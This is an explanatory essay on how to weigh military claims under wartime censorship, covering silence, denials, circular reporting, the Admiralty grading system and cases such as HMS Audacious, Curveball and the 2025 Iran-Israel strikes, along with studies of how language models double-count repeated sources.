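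Official totals may not reveal hits on military sites either. The Israeli military said that Iran launched 550 ballistic missiles in June 2025 and that 36 struck populated areas, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran Missile Strikes on Israeli Civilians Likely War Crimes* (2025). It grouped hits on or near military targets with interceptions and failures, so its statement doesn't show how many missiles hit bases. France 24 also counted 36 impacts, but its total included 4 on or near military sites, along with 28 at civilian sites, 3 on energy infrastructure and 1 on a research institute. Its ratio of 7 civilian impacts to 1 military impact depends on what its team could find, and the team found the military impacts through leaked amateur images and satellite data.

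Omissions can also change what a single strike appears to show. Ziv describes a missile that hit its target while fragments struck a nearby educational facility. The media could report the damage to the facility but could not mention the target. A model summarising that coverage would describe an attack on a school. To avoid this mistake, it could check a map for nearby military sites and distinguish where a missile landed from where it was aimed. A nearby base was not necessarily the target, though, since the attacker may have been aiming at homes. Human Rights Watch sent researchers to the sites of eight strikes, so its findings about individual attacks don't depend on the ratio in the news.

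### When silence counts against the party that keeps it

Governments can be silent too, and they often have proof that residents lack. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that if a seller can prove the quality of its goods at no cost, and buyers know this, buyers should assume the worst when the seller stays silent. Suppose quality ranges from 1 to 10. The seller with a 10 shows the proof. Buyers then know that anyone who stays silent has at most a 9, so the seller with a 9 shows proof too, rather than be taken for the average of the rest. The same reasoning applies to the seller with an 8, and so on down to the seller with a 1, who gains nothing by speaking.

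Southland could answer Northland's claim by taking photographers to the undamaged depot. Suppose it would do this 80% of the time if the depot were intact, and could not if the depot were gone. Southland's silence is then evidence for the claim, unlike the silence of frightened residents. If the credence in a hit starts at 0.5, Southland's silence should raise it to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 0.83.

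But the argument assumes that Southland has proof that is hard to fake, that people know it has this proof, and that showing it would do Southland little harm. War often makes the last assumption false. NPR's *How Iran's missile strike on Israel appears to have hit some targets* (2024) quoted an Israeli military spokesperson explaining after Iran's October 2024 attack, "We don't want to tip off Iran". An enemy that learns where its missiles landed, whether they hit or missed, can aim the next ones better. And if a ministry showed an intact base after every miss, its silence after other strikes would reveal the hits, so it has to keep quiet about misses to keep hits secret.

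If Southland follows such a policy, it might show an intact depot only 10% of the time. Its silence then raises the credence from 0.5 to just 0.53. How much silence should change a model's credence therefore depends mostly on how badly the model thinks the government needs secrecy.

A government's claim that security requires censorship is easier to believe if the rule existed before the attack and has also blocked good news. It is harder to believe if officials show journalists around intact bases whenever they can, or if the enemy already has pictures of the site. A government may also need secrecy and want to avoid embarrassment at the same time. The media sociologist Jerome Bourdon told the news agency AFP that Israel's restrictions had a real security purpose but also preserved uncertainty about the country's vulnerability, according to Al Arabiya's *Iran strikes damage hard to assess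 under Israeli military censorship*. A model therefore shouldn't treat evidence of one motive as ruling out the other.

The disclosure argument also applies to Northland. If its ministry usually publishes footage of successful strikes within a day but has published none from Tarn, a hit is less likely. The missing footage is weaker evidence if publishing it would reveal something secret, such as a drone's position.

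### What a denial adds

A government's denial is evidence against a claim to the extent that the government denies false claims more often than true ones. If Southland denies 90% of Northland's false claims and 30% of its true ones, a denial has a likelihood ratio of 1/3 and lowers a credence of 0.5 to 0.25. If Southland denies 90% of both, a denial leaves the credence at 0.5. A senior manager at a foreign media outlet in Israel told Ziv that in many cases officials had reported no strikes or damage and journalists later discovered that a target had been hit. This suggests such denials deserve limited weight, though the manager gave no figure for how often they proved correct.

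A model should also check whether an official has denied the claim. In October 2024 the American national security adviser called Iran's attack "defeated and ineffective", and Israel's military said that its air force bases "remain operational". Satellite images then showed that dozens of missiles had struck near an Israeli air base and damaged one of its runways, according to NPR's *Satellite images show dozens of Iranian missiles struck near Israeli air base* (2024). The base may well have been operational, since aircraft can use another runway or wait for repairs. A model would therefore be wrong to report "remain operational" as a denial that missiles hit Israel's bases.

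A ministry's evasive response to a claim can support that claim if the ministry normally rejects false claims plainly. If it never discusses military sites, an evasive response shows little. To tell these cases apart, a model would need examples of how the ministry answered earlier claims, including some that turned out to be false.

### HMS Audacious

On 27 October 1914 the British battleship HMS Audacious struck a mine off the north coast of Ireland and sank. Admiral John Jellicoe, who commanded the Grand Fleet, arranged for the navy to keep the loss secret. Scientific American's *Battleship Disaster Coverup, 1914* attributes the secrecy to fear for the navy's prestige and for morale, while History of War's *HMS Audacious* stresses that the fleet had no significant advantage in numbers over Germany's at the time. The British press cooperated, and in December the Illustrated War News printed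 pictures of the ship with text that described her class in general terms and did not mention that she had sunk.

The sinking did not stay secret abroad. Foreign passengers on the liner Olympic had watched the ship in trouble and taken photographs. American publications printed pictures, and Germany had accepted the loss by 19 November, just over three weeks after the sinking, according to The Wartime Memories Project. The British government did not announce the loss until 14 November 1918, three days after the war ended. *Belated Announcement* (1918), in New Zealand's Dominion, remarked that the government had persistently refused to confirm what everybody knew.

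British newspapers therefore printed almost nothing about the loss for four years, while American newspapers covered it heavily within weeks. Someone who read only the London papers could not have learned whether the ship was afloat. Reinhard Scheer, Jellicoe's German opponent, later approved of the British for hiding a weakness, but once Germany had accepted the loss, silence could no longer hide it from the enemy. The British government stayed silent anyway, so a long silence is weak evidence that there is still much to protect.

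### The radar analysis of July 2025

During the June 2025 war, Iran claimed to have hit 16 strategic sites in Israel. Israeli authorities played down the damage, and local journalists could not report hits on bases. In early July, less than two weeks after the ceasefire, the British newspaper The Telegraph reported that six Iranian missiles had hit five Israeli military installations. These included the Tel Nof air base, the Glilot and Zipporit bases, and a base near Tulkarem, according to Israel Hayom's *Israeli military official admits* (2025).

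The evidence came from researchers at Oregon State University who compare satellite radar data over time to find changes in buildings that suggest a blast. A censor who controls journalists in Israel cannot control radar satellites. The Jerusalem Post explained, however, that certainty would require reporters on the ground or satellite photographs, and JNS's *Iranian missiles said to have hit five IDF bases during war* (2025) described the findings as initial. Asked about them, the Israeli military said only that its units had "maintained functional continuity".

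Other evidence soon supported the main finding. The Jerusalem Post said it had independently confirmed the report, but did not explain how. On 8 July an Israeli military official told Reuters that missiles had hit some military sites. Cornwell's *Israeli military official says Iran hit some military sites last month* describes this as apparently the first public acknowledgement. The admission deserves considerable weight because it went against Israel's interest. But the official said that "very few" sites were affected and would not name them, so the admission confirms that missiles hit bases but does not confirm the figures of six and five.

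France 24's later count gives only partial support. Its team identified a hit on Camp Moshe Dayan, north of Tel Aviv, from an amateur video and photographs, and found that no authority or media outlet had reported it. For Tel Nof and Zipporit, however, the team relied on the Oregon data, so it did not independently confirm the radar findings there.

If a model in late June 2025 had denied that Iran hit Israeli bases because the Israeli press reported no hits, it would have wrongly rejected a true claim. Repeating Iran's figure of 16 as fact would also have been a mistake. France 24 verified eight strikes on military, energy and research sites. Iran may have counted "strategic sites" differently, and the rest of the gap could come from Iranian exaggeration or from hits that nobody has yet been able to show. The evidence available in June justified saying that hits on bases were plausible and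 that Israeli law would have kept them out of the news.

### What should still leak through

"The censor hid it" can be used to defend any claim, including a false one. A censorship law applies whether missiles hit or miss, so it isn't evidence of a hit. The law only makes silence weaker evidence against a hit. Before a model attributes a lack of evidence to censorship, it should work out which traces the event would leave beyond the censor's control and look for them.

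The wars of 2025 and 2026 produced many examples of indirect evidence. Gulf governments could arrest people for filming, but they couldn't hide the smoke from burning fuel tanks at the Dubai and Kuwait airports. After missiles hit the Haifa refinery, its owner told the Tel Aviv Stock Exchange that the plant would not return to full operation until October and estimated the damage at $150 million to $200 million. In August 2025 the Israeli outlet Walla reported that the prime minister's office at the Kirya, a military headquarters in Tel Aviv, was unusable and needed renovation, but gave no cause. CJR treats the omission as a likely sign of censorship. A model that searches only for "missile strike" could miss all of this evidence, because none of it is a report of a strike.

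Under the same censorship law, large events should leave more traces than small ones, and the traces should accumulate. Suppose Northland says that it damaged a hangar at an air base, and coverage of such damage is only 0.1 even after a month. A month of silence then lowers a credence of 0.2 only to about 0.18. Now suppose Northland says that it destroyed the whole base and killed 400 people. If the claim were true, families would hold funerals, aircraft would disappear from satellite photographs, and someone abroad would hear from a relative. If coverage after a month is 0.9, silence lowers the credence from 0.2 to about 0.02.

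The larger claim could still be true if the satellite company withheld its pictures and the families are too frightened to speak. A model should check for this, for example by finding out whether the company has published images of other bases. But each cover-up the claim requires is another assumption. If a cover-up would succeed only one time in ten, the probability that the base was destroyed and the destruction was hidden is only a tenth of the original probability that it was destroyed. Evidence of a cover-up, rather than the mere suggestion of one, could restore some of the lost credence.

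A specific act of censorship can be evidence even though a general censorship law is not, because officials are more likely to intervene where there is something to hide. On 13 June 2025 a Fox News reporter said live that a missile had hit a building in the Kirya complex. A man told him to go back, and the cameraman had to point the camera at the ground. Viewers could reasonably have taken this as support for the report. France 24 later established from photographs and video that the missile had hit a 32-storey residential building next to the complex. The interruption was good evidence that the place was sensitive, but it did little to show which building the missile had hit.

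## When a second report counts as corroboration

Suppose a second account of the Tarn strike appears that afternoon. The captain of a freighter anchored offshore tells his company that he saw a fireball behind the port during the night. If he did, the model now has two observations of the same event. But if he saw only a distant glow and called it a fireball after hearing Northland's announcement on the radio, his report adds little to the announcement.

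### Independent reports

Two reports are independent, in the sense that matters here, if neither makes the other more likely once we fix whether the claim is true. For a claim H and reports E1 and E2, this means:

P(E2 | E1, H) = P(E2 | H) and P(E2 | E1, not H) = P(E2 | not H)

Independent reports still tend to agree, because the same event causes both. The definition excludes agreement for any other reason, such as a shared press release. When it holds, the likelihood ratios multiply:

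odds after both reports = odds before × ratio of E1 × ratio of E2

If the prior probability of a hit on the depot is 0.2, or odds of 0.25, and Northland's announcement has the same likelihood ratio of 3 as in the air base example, the announcement alone raises the odds to 0.75 and the credence to about 0.43. If the captain would report a fireball with probability 0.4 after a missile hit on the depot and 0.05 without one, the captain's report has a ratio of 8. Together the two reports raise the odds to 0.25 × 3 × 8, or 6, and the credence to about 0.86.

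Multiplying is a mistake when the reports share an origin. If a model treated five of the forty news sites as independent, it would multiply the odds by 3 five times and reach a credence of 0.98, when the correct figure would still be 0.43.

### When the second report may be a copy

A model rarely knows whether the second outlet copied the first. Let r be the probability that it did. A copying outlet repeats the claim whether or not it is true. An outlet that makes its own inquiries reports the event with probability a if it happened and b if it did not. Once the model has seen the first report, the likelihood ratio of the second is:

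[r + (1 − r)a] / [r + (1 − r)b]

With a = 0.8 and b = 0.1, the ratio is 8 if the outlet certainly did its own reporting. It falls to 3 if the chance of copying, r, is 0.2, to 1.6 at r = 0.5, and to about 1.3 at r = 0.7. It drops quickly because copying makes agreement on a false claim much more common. If the claim is false, the probability of a second report rises from 0.1 with no copying to 0.28 at r = 0.2.

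A newspaper's good reputation offers little protection against counting a copied story as corroboration. Suppose a careful newspaper would report a false strike only 1% of the time. When it does its own reporting, its report is 80 times as likely if the strike happened as if it didn't. A one-in-five chance that it merely copied this story reduces that ratio to 4. The model should therefore spend less effort assessing the newspaper's general standing and more finding out whether its reporter saw anything or spoke to anyone who did.

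New wording and new names aren't reliable signs of fresh reporting. Metales and colleagues tested software that flags a report as a copy if more than 60% of its names, numbers and quotations appear in an earlier one. It caught 91% of articles that a language model had reworded, and wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 pairs of independent reports. But it caught only 17% of pairs in which journalists had written their own articles from the same source. A journalist who phones a retired general for comment on Northland's announcement adds a name and a quotation, but no new observation of Tarn.

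A fixed rule requiring two sources also works badly when a model can't reliably identify copies. In a news stream simulated by Metales and colleagues, half of the true claims had only one origin, so the rule blocked them. It also accepted 57% of the lies that spread through ten copies, because a lie appeared to have a second origin if the model missed even one copy. It accepted every lie that two sources had agreed on in advance. Removing the detected copies and letting an AI judge weigh the remaining reports reduced the share of copied lies accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points compared with showing the judge every report. It reduced the share of true claims accepted by at most 4.2 points on average.

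### Partly dependent reports

Reports can share an origin and still add something to each other. Ten analysts who study the same blurred video of the port may each notice different details, but all ten will be wrong if the video shows another town. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* gives a formula for how much such reports are worth together, assuming normally distributed errors. If the errors of m equally accurate reports have a pairwise correlation of ρ, the reports are worth m / [1 + ρ(m − 1)] independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, ten analysts are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more analysts can never raise that above 2.

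An experiment in the same paper shows what happens when a system ignores this. A small language model estimated a fictional company's revenue from one memo, up to 32 times. Pooling the estimates as if they were independent gave ranges that should have contained the true value 95% of the time. They contained it 94% of the time with one estimate, but only 26% of the time with 32.

Independence also depends on the claim. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) points out that two articles can share an origin for one claim and have separate evidence for another. Two newspapers might both get their account of the strike on Tarn from Northland's ministry but send their own reporters to the hospital. They would then count as one source for the strike and two for the number of wounded.

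### Two reporters under one censor

Reporters who observe an event independently may still not publish independently. Suppose ten reporters work separately in Tarn, and each would publish news of a real hit with probability 0.8 if the censor allowed it. The censor makes one decision for each event and blocks all the reports nine times out of ten. After a real hit, a given reporter publishes nothing with probability 0.92, and all ten publish nothing with probability 0.90. The silence of the other nine therefore adds almost no information. A model that treated the ten silences as independent would multiply 0.92 by itself ten times and get 0.43. It would then lower a credence of 0.5 that a hit occurred to 0.30 instead of 0.47.

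Two honest reporters whose accounts have passed the same censor corroborate each other about the damage they describe. But if neither mentions something, that is very little evidence about whether it happened, because the censor may have cut it from both accounts.

Two foreign newspapers that rely on the same leaked video provide only one observation, even if both are free to publish whatever they like. The passengers who photographed HMS Audacious, by contrast, had seen the ship themselves.

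### Agreement between enemies, and physical traces

If Northland claims a hit and Southland admits it, the ratios of 3 and 30 from the air base example multiply to 90, which raises a credence of 0.2 to about 0.96. Agreement between enemies is strong evidence because they usually have opposite motives for lying. For the claim to be false, Northland would normally have to boast or make a mistake, and Southland would have to invent a loss that embarrasses it.

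This reasoning applies only to what both sides agree on. If Northland says it destroyed a depot and Southland says a warehouse caught fire, they agree only that there was a fire. Iran and an Israeli official both eventually said that missiles had hit Israeli military sites in June 2025, but they did not agree on how many. Enemies can also share a motive to mislead. Both might want to blame a third country for an attack, or hide civilian deaths that each helped to cause. And if a Southland official has not heard from the base and is only repeating Northland's announcement, the admission does not corroborate it.

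Physical traces count as sources too. A satellite can photograph a crater or detect the heat of a fire, and a seismometer can record the shock of an explosion. These instruments can fail, but Northland's announcement does not affect their readings. Suppose a heat sensor would detect a fire at the depot with probability 0.6 if missiles had hit it and 0.02 if they had not. A detection then has a ratio of 30. If the depot stands beside a steelworks, the probabilities might be 0.8 and 0.5, and the ratio would be only 1.6.

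Physical evidence usually establishes less than the claim it is used to support. A seismic record can show that something exploded at ten past three, but not whether the cause was a missile or a crate of shells that workers dropped, or who fired the missile if there was one. Interpretation can also depend on the original claim, since an analyst who has read the announcement of a missile strike may see one in an ambiguous image. Two analysts who examine the same satellite image provide two interpretations of one observation.

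### When agreement is too complete

More agreeing reports can sometimes make a claim less credible. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a Roman pot dug up in Britain. A test for British clay is wrong 30% of the time, so the laboratory repeats it. But 1% of pots contain an additive that makes the test positive 90% of the time, wherever the pot was made. The first five positive results make a British origin more likely. Further positives reduce its probability towards 50%, because an ordinary pot would probably have produced a negative result by then.

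The paper applies the same reasoning to witnesses who identify a suspect in a police line-up. In its model, a witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time, and guilt is initially as likely as innocence. If one line-up in 100 is so biased that 90% of witnesses pick the suspect regardless of guilt, no number of unanimous witnesses can bring the probability of guilt to 95%. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 has this bias, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

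Censorship makes this more important because honest sources will rarely all report the same strike. Suppose ten accounts regularly post from Tarn. Each would risk reporting a real strike with probability 0.2, and would report a false one with probability 0.02. There is also a 1% chance that Northland controls all ten and will make them report a strike whether or not one happened. If exactly two accounts report a strike, a credence of 0.2 should rise to about 0.83. If all ten do, it should stay at about 0.2, because ten honest residents would all report only about one real strike in ten million.

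In this example, the posts' unanimity makes them worthless as evidence for the claim, but it doesn't count against the claim either. The same is true of an announcement that Northland would make whether or not the claim were true. Unanimity is much less suspicious when people can speak freely about something everyone can see, such as a fire across the whole port.

Some models become more doubtful when supposed rivals agree too closely. Metales and colleagues showed models three identical reports of invented claims. When they replaced the made-up outlets with Reuters, AP and BBC News, phi4 accepted 55% of the false claims, down from 90%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 50%, down from 76%, though the experiment does not show why.

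### The transport aircraft that never reached Iran

Circular reporting occurs when several outlets repeat one report and people mistake it for several reports. Intelligence services have made related mistakes, as with the Iraqi defector code-named Curveball. A claim from June 2025 shows how circular reporting can happen in the news and then in chatbots' answers.

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June. Over the following weekend, self-proclaimed open-source analysts posted that Chinese cargo planes had landed in Iran, although its airspace was closed. The China-Global South Project's *Chinese Cargo Planes Secretly Ferrying Supplies to Iran, Claim Online Sleuths* repeated the claim with a note that the project did not know whether it was true. The evidence was screenshots from the flight-tracking site Flightradar24, including one with an aircraft icon over Iran.

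The flights belonged to Cargolux, a Luxembourg freight airline. On 15 June the company denied that any of its flights used Iranian airspace and suggested an app had displayed incorrect data, according to Chronicle.lu (2025). Two days later the British newspaper The Telegraph published the story anyway. Charter97's *The Telegraph* (2025), a retelling on a Belarusian news site, said at least three Boeing 747s had flown to Iran, though their listed destination was Luxembourg. In Hong Kong, The Standard's *Mysterious disappearance of Chinese cargo flights near Iran raises questions* cited The Telegraph and Fox News. Business Today (2025), an Indian magazine, was still repeating The Telegraph's account on 20 June.

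Fox News also quoted a more mundane explanation from the China researcher Tuvia Gering. Cargolux regularly flies from China to Europe with a stop in Turkmenistan, close to the Iranian border. Some tracking sites lose the signal shortly before landing and keep drawing the expected route, which appears to enter Iran. The same aircraft leave Turkmenistan a few hours later. The Washington Stand reported that France 24 had found support for this on another tracking site, FlightAware, which appeared to show the three flights stopping in Ashgabat and continuing towards Luxembourg.

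If Gering was right, the icon over Iran was a computer's estimate of where the aircraft would go next, and none of the many articles contained an observation of an aircraft in Iran. The outlets had added experts' guesses about the cargo, which made their stories look different but added no evidence that a plane had landed.

In *AI False Claims Monitor*, a report by the news-rating company NewsGuard, Talbot and Olson (2025) asked 11 leading chatbots about the flights six days after the claim first appeared. Six of the chatbots repeated it as fact. The AI company Perplexity's automated X account wrote that "Multiple credible reports confirm" the landing. The account of xAI's chatbot Grok also treated the landing as real and suggested the plane was probably carrying military equipment or sanctioned goods.

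Cargolux's denial alone would not have settled the matter, because an airline caught carrying weapons would probably deny it and a Chinese state airline owns part of Cargolux. But the denial was easy to check. Talbot and Olson looked up the flight numbers in Flightradar24's history and found that none of the flights had landed in Iran or crossed its airspace, and Flightradar24's communications director confirmed this. Their check clears these flights but doesn't rule out shipments from China to Iran by another route.

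A chatbot could have avoided the error without calling the airline. It could have checked whether any of the articles cited someone who had seen a plane land in Iran, and it would have found that none did. It could also have searched for Cargolux and found the denial, which came out before The Telegraph's story.

### "Whose Facts Win?"

Perplexity's mention of "multiple credible reports" suggests that the standing and number of its sources may both influence a chatbot. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) measured how these two factors interact in 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models came from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families and had 3 to 72 billion parameters.

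The researchers made 7,440 pairs of conflicting descriptions of 373 people, buildings, events and other entities by changing one detail at a time, such as a date of birth. The entities were fictional, so the models could not already know the answers. Each model saw the two descriptions as tables and had to choose between the conflicting details. The researchers then attributed the tables to invented government agencies, newspapers, social media users or named people, and measured how much the probability of each answer changed. They showed every pair in both orders because many models favour a table based on its position.

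All 13 models preferred information with a source to information without one. Across the models, government agencies ranked first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 preferred both government agencies and newspapers to both individuals and social media users. Models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers. Even when the models could reply that the question was unanswerable, most still usually chose one of the two details.

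The researchers then gave the models conflicting information from a government agency and social media users. When two users each had a table with the same detail, every model switched to the users' version, and the preference moved by 33.9 points on average. To test whether the models were following the majority, the researchers put both users' names on a single table. This moved the preference by only 6.2 points, and the models stayed with the government. But when one user's table appeared twice, the preference moved by 30.0 points and every model switched again, so repeating the text had a much larger effect than adding a second person.

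The researchers told the models to assess the credibility of the sources and not to let simple repetition influence them. This weakened the effect, but in most cases not enough to restore the original ranking.

They therefore fine-tuned a small model, Gemma-3-4B, so that its answers when a table was repeated matched the original model's answers when it was not. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this reduced the effect of repetition by 79.2% when a government source was set against an unattributed one, and kept 72.5% of the original preference for the government source. It also worked on types of source not in the training data.

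This experiment isolates the effect of repetition well, but the models chose between two equally plausible details in tables and could not reason step by step. In real searches, reports differ in plausibility, and their wording may reveal who copied whom.

### Newer models

Later studies have tested repetition and shared origins on other models, with mixed results. Metales and colleagues gave models false claims about invented people. When the models saw three identical reports instead of one, Llama 3.2's acceptance rate rose from 6% to 71%, and phi4's rose from 21% to 90%. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% of the claims after a single report, which left little room for repetition to increase the rate.

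Gemini 2.5 Pro made the opposite error. It accepted 64% of the false claims after one report, but none after three reports with a note that they all reprinted one story. It also rejected all the true claims in that condition. Its credence should have been the same as after one report. Many true claims under censorship have only one source, and labeling them as single-source could lead a model like this to reject them.

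Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) tested more recent models in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, using problems with an exact correct answer. In each problem, two sources made three reports each, and the prompt stated how strongly each source's reports depended on each other. When three agreeing reports were worth 1.70 independent ones, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave them almost exactly that weight. Claude Haiku 5.5 counted three identical copies as 2.9 independent ones. GPT-6 Luna's answers stayed too close to the prior.

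Telling models to count each source once made Haiku more accurate when the reports were copies but less accurate when they were independent. It also made Opus and Sol less accurate when the reports were independent, because they followed the instruction and ignored useful evidence. Developers should therefore test such an instruction on their model before using it.

Zhang and colleagues also found that newer models can take into account whether reports share an origin. When two speakers agreed, giving them separate original evidence instead of one shared record changed GPT-5.4's choices by 75.0 percentage points and GPT-6 Sol's by 42.3. But when the evidence was arranged differently, separate evidence changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by only 0.7 points.

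When testing this ability, the researchers in all three studies told the models where the reports came from or how they depended on each other. A chatbot researching Tarn has to find that out itself. *GraphEcho* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that extra paths to the same evidence made all the untrained agents tested repeat more of their steps. Training reduced the repetition, but the agents then reached fewer distinct sources, and their accuracy on scientific claims fell. So an agent can avoid counting a source twice and still miss the independent witness it needs to corroborate a report.

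### When the trusted government is fighting the war

None of these later experiments repeated the comparison between governments and individuals on the newest models, but related work suggests that source labels matter. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) found that research agents adopted misleading content 61.0% of the time when it came from high-authority sources and 46.2% when it came from low-authority ones. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) found that labeling a group as experts influenced models more than the group's size did. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that swapping the named sources changed which news stories models selected, and that telling models to avoid bias did little to help.

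Preferring government sources was reasonable in many of the cases that Schuster and colleagues tested. Their invented agencies included civil registries, which would normally know a person's date of birth and have no reason to lie about it. Northland's defence ministry may know just as much about its own missiles, but it has a strong reason to exaggerate what they hit. A model that responds mainly to the word "government" would trust both the registry and the ministry.

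Censorship makes the problem worse because a government can silence the residents and newspapers that might contradict it, leaving only its own statement, which comes from the type of source the model trusts most. If two governments disagree, the model's preference for government sources doesn't help it choose between them. It might then accept whichever statement appears more often in its search results.

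In the test between government and social media sources, the fine-tuning remedy greatly reduced the effect of repetition but increased the preference for the government from 3.4 to 9.1 points. A model trained this way would be harder to mislead by repeating one post, but it might be easier to mislead with a false official statement. It might also discount two residents who independently gave the same short account, because their reports would look like repetition.

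Reversing the ranking would be no better, because anyone can invent a resident of Tarn, and a government's admission against its own interest can be the best evidence available. Schuster and colleagues themselves say that no ranking of sources is right in every context. A model should instead judge what each source could know about the claim and what it would gain by lying.

Suppose Southland denies the strike on the depot, and the denial has a likelihood ratio of 1/3. Two unconnected residents each report seeing the depot burn, and each report has a ratio of 5. Together the three statements multiply the odds by about 8.3, which raises a credence of 0.2 to about 0.68. A model that always ranked governments above individuals would tell the user that the strike did not happen.

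## How intelligence services grade sources and reports

Since the Second World War, intelligence services have tried to judge the source and the report separately, with a letter for the source and a number for the report. A model that always ranks governments above residents judges a report by who made it.

### The Admiralty system

The British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed the system during the war. Ewen Montagu, who served there, credited the system to its director, John Godfrey. NATO members and the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) still use versions of it. The letter stands for the source's reliability and the number for the information's credibility. The US Army defines the grades roughly as follows.

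| Letter | Source reliability | Number | Information credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reliable: no doubts, and a record of complete reliability | 1 | Confirmed: independent sources support it, and it is logical and fits other information |
| B | Usually reliable: minor doubts, mostly valid reports | 2 | Probably true: unconfirmed, but logical and fits other information |
| C | Fairly reliable: some doubts, some valid reports | 3 | Possibly true: unconfirmed, reasonably logical, agrees with some other information |
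| D | Not usually reliable: significant doubts, some valid reports | 4 | Doubtful: unconfirmed, possible but not logical, no other information on the subject |
| E | Unreliable: a record of invalid reports | 5 | Improbable: unconfirmed, not logical, and other information contradicts it |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

A possibly true report from a fairly reliable source is graded C3. The analyst who uses the grade is often not the officer who assigned it, so may know little about the source beyond those two characters.

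The officer must choose the letter and the number separately, because good sources sometimes pass on rumours and liars sometimes tell the truth. Separate grades also prevent double counting. Suppose the other evidence alone gives a report a probability of 0.3, and the source's record justifies a likelihood ratio of 10. Combining the two gives a probability of 0.81. If the officer has already given the report a better number because they trust the source, and the analyst then adjusts for the letter as well, the source's record is counted twice and the probability rises to 0.98.

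Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) say the number refers to the probability that the information is true. Taken literally, that probability depends on the source, since a good source makes a report more likely to be true. The number can be independent of the source, as the rule requires, only if it is based solely on how plausible the report is and what other evidence supports it.

A single-source claim can get at most an A2, however good the source, because a 1 requires confirmation from an independent source. Forty copies of Northland's announcement still count as one source, though a careless officer might take them for confirmation. Some newer versions of the scale make that mistake easier by calling grade 1 "completely credible" without mentioning other sources.

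F means that nobody has a basis for judging the source, and 6 means the same about the report, so neither is the bottom of its scale. A reader used to American school marks could easily mistake F for a failing grade. A developer who made the same mistake might tell an agent to discard everything graded below C, which would remove reports from every new witness in a censored city along with those from known liars.

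Censorship can also affect the number. A logical report gets a 3 if it agrees with some other information, but a censor may have suppressed all the other information. A surprising report that nobody else mentions fits the definition of a 4, "doubtful", even if the law is the reason for the silence. When there is very little coverage, a 6 is often more accurate.

### Grading three reports

Northland's defence ministry says that its missiles destroyed the depot at Tarn. The ministry has exaggerated damage all year, but some of its claims have proved right, so it gets a D. Northland has missiles of that range and attacked two other ports last week, so the claim is possible but unconfirmed, which makes the grade D3. If the freighter captain saw a fire before hearing any news, an officer could give a 1 to the claim that something burned near the port. The claim that missiles destroyed the depot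 would stay at 3, because the captain couldn't see what was burning.

An unknown account posts that a missile killed Tarn's harbourmaster at noon. The poster has no record, and no other information about the harbourmaster is available, so the grade is F6. A model that treats F6 as "probably false" might tell the user that the harbourmaster is alive. It should look for evidence that he is alive or dead, such as a port notice with someone else's signature.

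Southland's defence ministry, which has hidden nine out of ten hits on its air bases, admits that a missile damaged a runway. The ministry gets an E for its record, and the admission gets a 2 because it is logical and fits the pattern of recent attacks. An analyst who sees E2 may discount the report because of the letter, although an admission like this had a likelihood ratio of 10 in the earlier example. To prevent this, an officer could give the ministry one letter for its denials and another for its admissions, or add a sentence about the ministry's motives.

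### Curveball

Curveball was the code name of an Iraqi chemical engineer who said that Iraq made biological weapons in mobile facilities. American officials learned of him in early 2000 through Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, which questioned him and passed on what he said. The WMD Commission, a presidential inquiry that reported in 2005, traced how his story became a confident claim by the US government.

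The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) issued almost 100 reports from Curveball between January 2000 and September 2001. In December 2000 an intelligence report attributed his claims to "credible reporting from a single source" and said that analysts couldn't confirm that Iraq had produced biological agents. By October 2001 the CIA had judged that Iraq was producing at least three such agents. In September 2002 the CIA's director, George Tenet, told senators that "we know" Iraq had developed mobile plants. A month later the National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment by the American agencies, stated with high confidence that Iraq "has" biological weapons, although the agencies were still relying mainly on Curveball.

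The estimate attributed its claim about the mobile plants to "multiple sensitive sources". There were three besides Curveball, and each had supplied one report. The Iraqi National Congress, an exile group, had provided one of these sources. The CIA and a foreign service judged him a fabricator in early 2002. DIA issued a warning that May but didn't withdraw his report, and analysts were using it again by July. Another source took back his story in October 2003. The third had described fermentation units on trucks and railway cars, and the commission found problems with his reporting too.

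The agencies also confused the reliability of the source with the credibility of the information, which the Admiralty system grades separately. The estimate called Curveball "credible", apparently meaning that his descriptions were technically plausible, but most readers would have taken it to mean that he was reliable. Nobody had established that, because DIA's collectors saw themselves as a "conduit" and left the checking to analysts, who could judge the content of his reports but had no access to him. A fair grade in 2000 might have been F3, meaning that his reliability could not be judged and his information was possibly true.

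Several people did doubt him:

- An American official who met Curveball in May 2000 reported that he seemed to have a hangover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none.
- In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that much of his reporting was probably true, but that parts of his behaviour were typical of fabricators.
- That autumn a German representative told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball was "crazy" and might be making things up. The division chief thought this was "no big deal", because he assumed the agencies had other evidence.
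- In December a CIA officer argued at a meeting that the supposed corroboration showed only that Curveball had been to a site, and did not show that he knew of any weapons work there. A weapons analyst replied that his reporting was detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source, and the analyst's view prevailed.

Satellite images also contradicted him, showing a wall across the path that he said the mobile trailers used. Analysts dismissed this, speculating that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to deceive American intelligence. A CIA memorandum even cited years of fruitless searches by UN inspectors as a sign that the plants were "well hidden". People reason the same way in wartime when they explain missing evidence by saying that the censor hid it. Here, that reasoning protected a false claim because nobody asked what evidence to expect if there were no plants.

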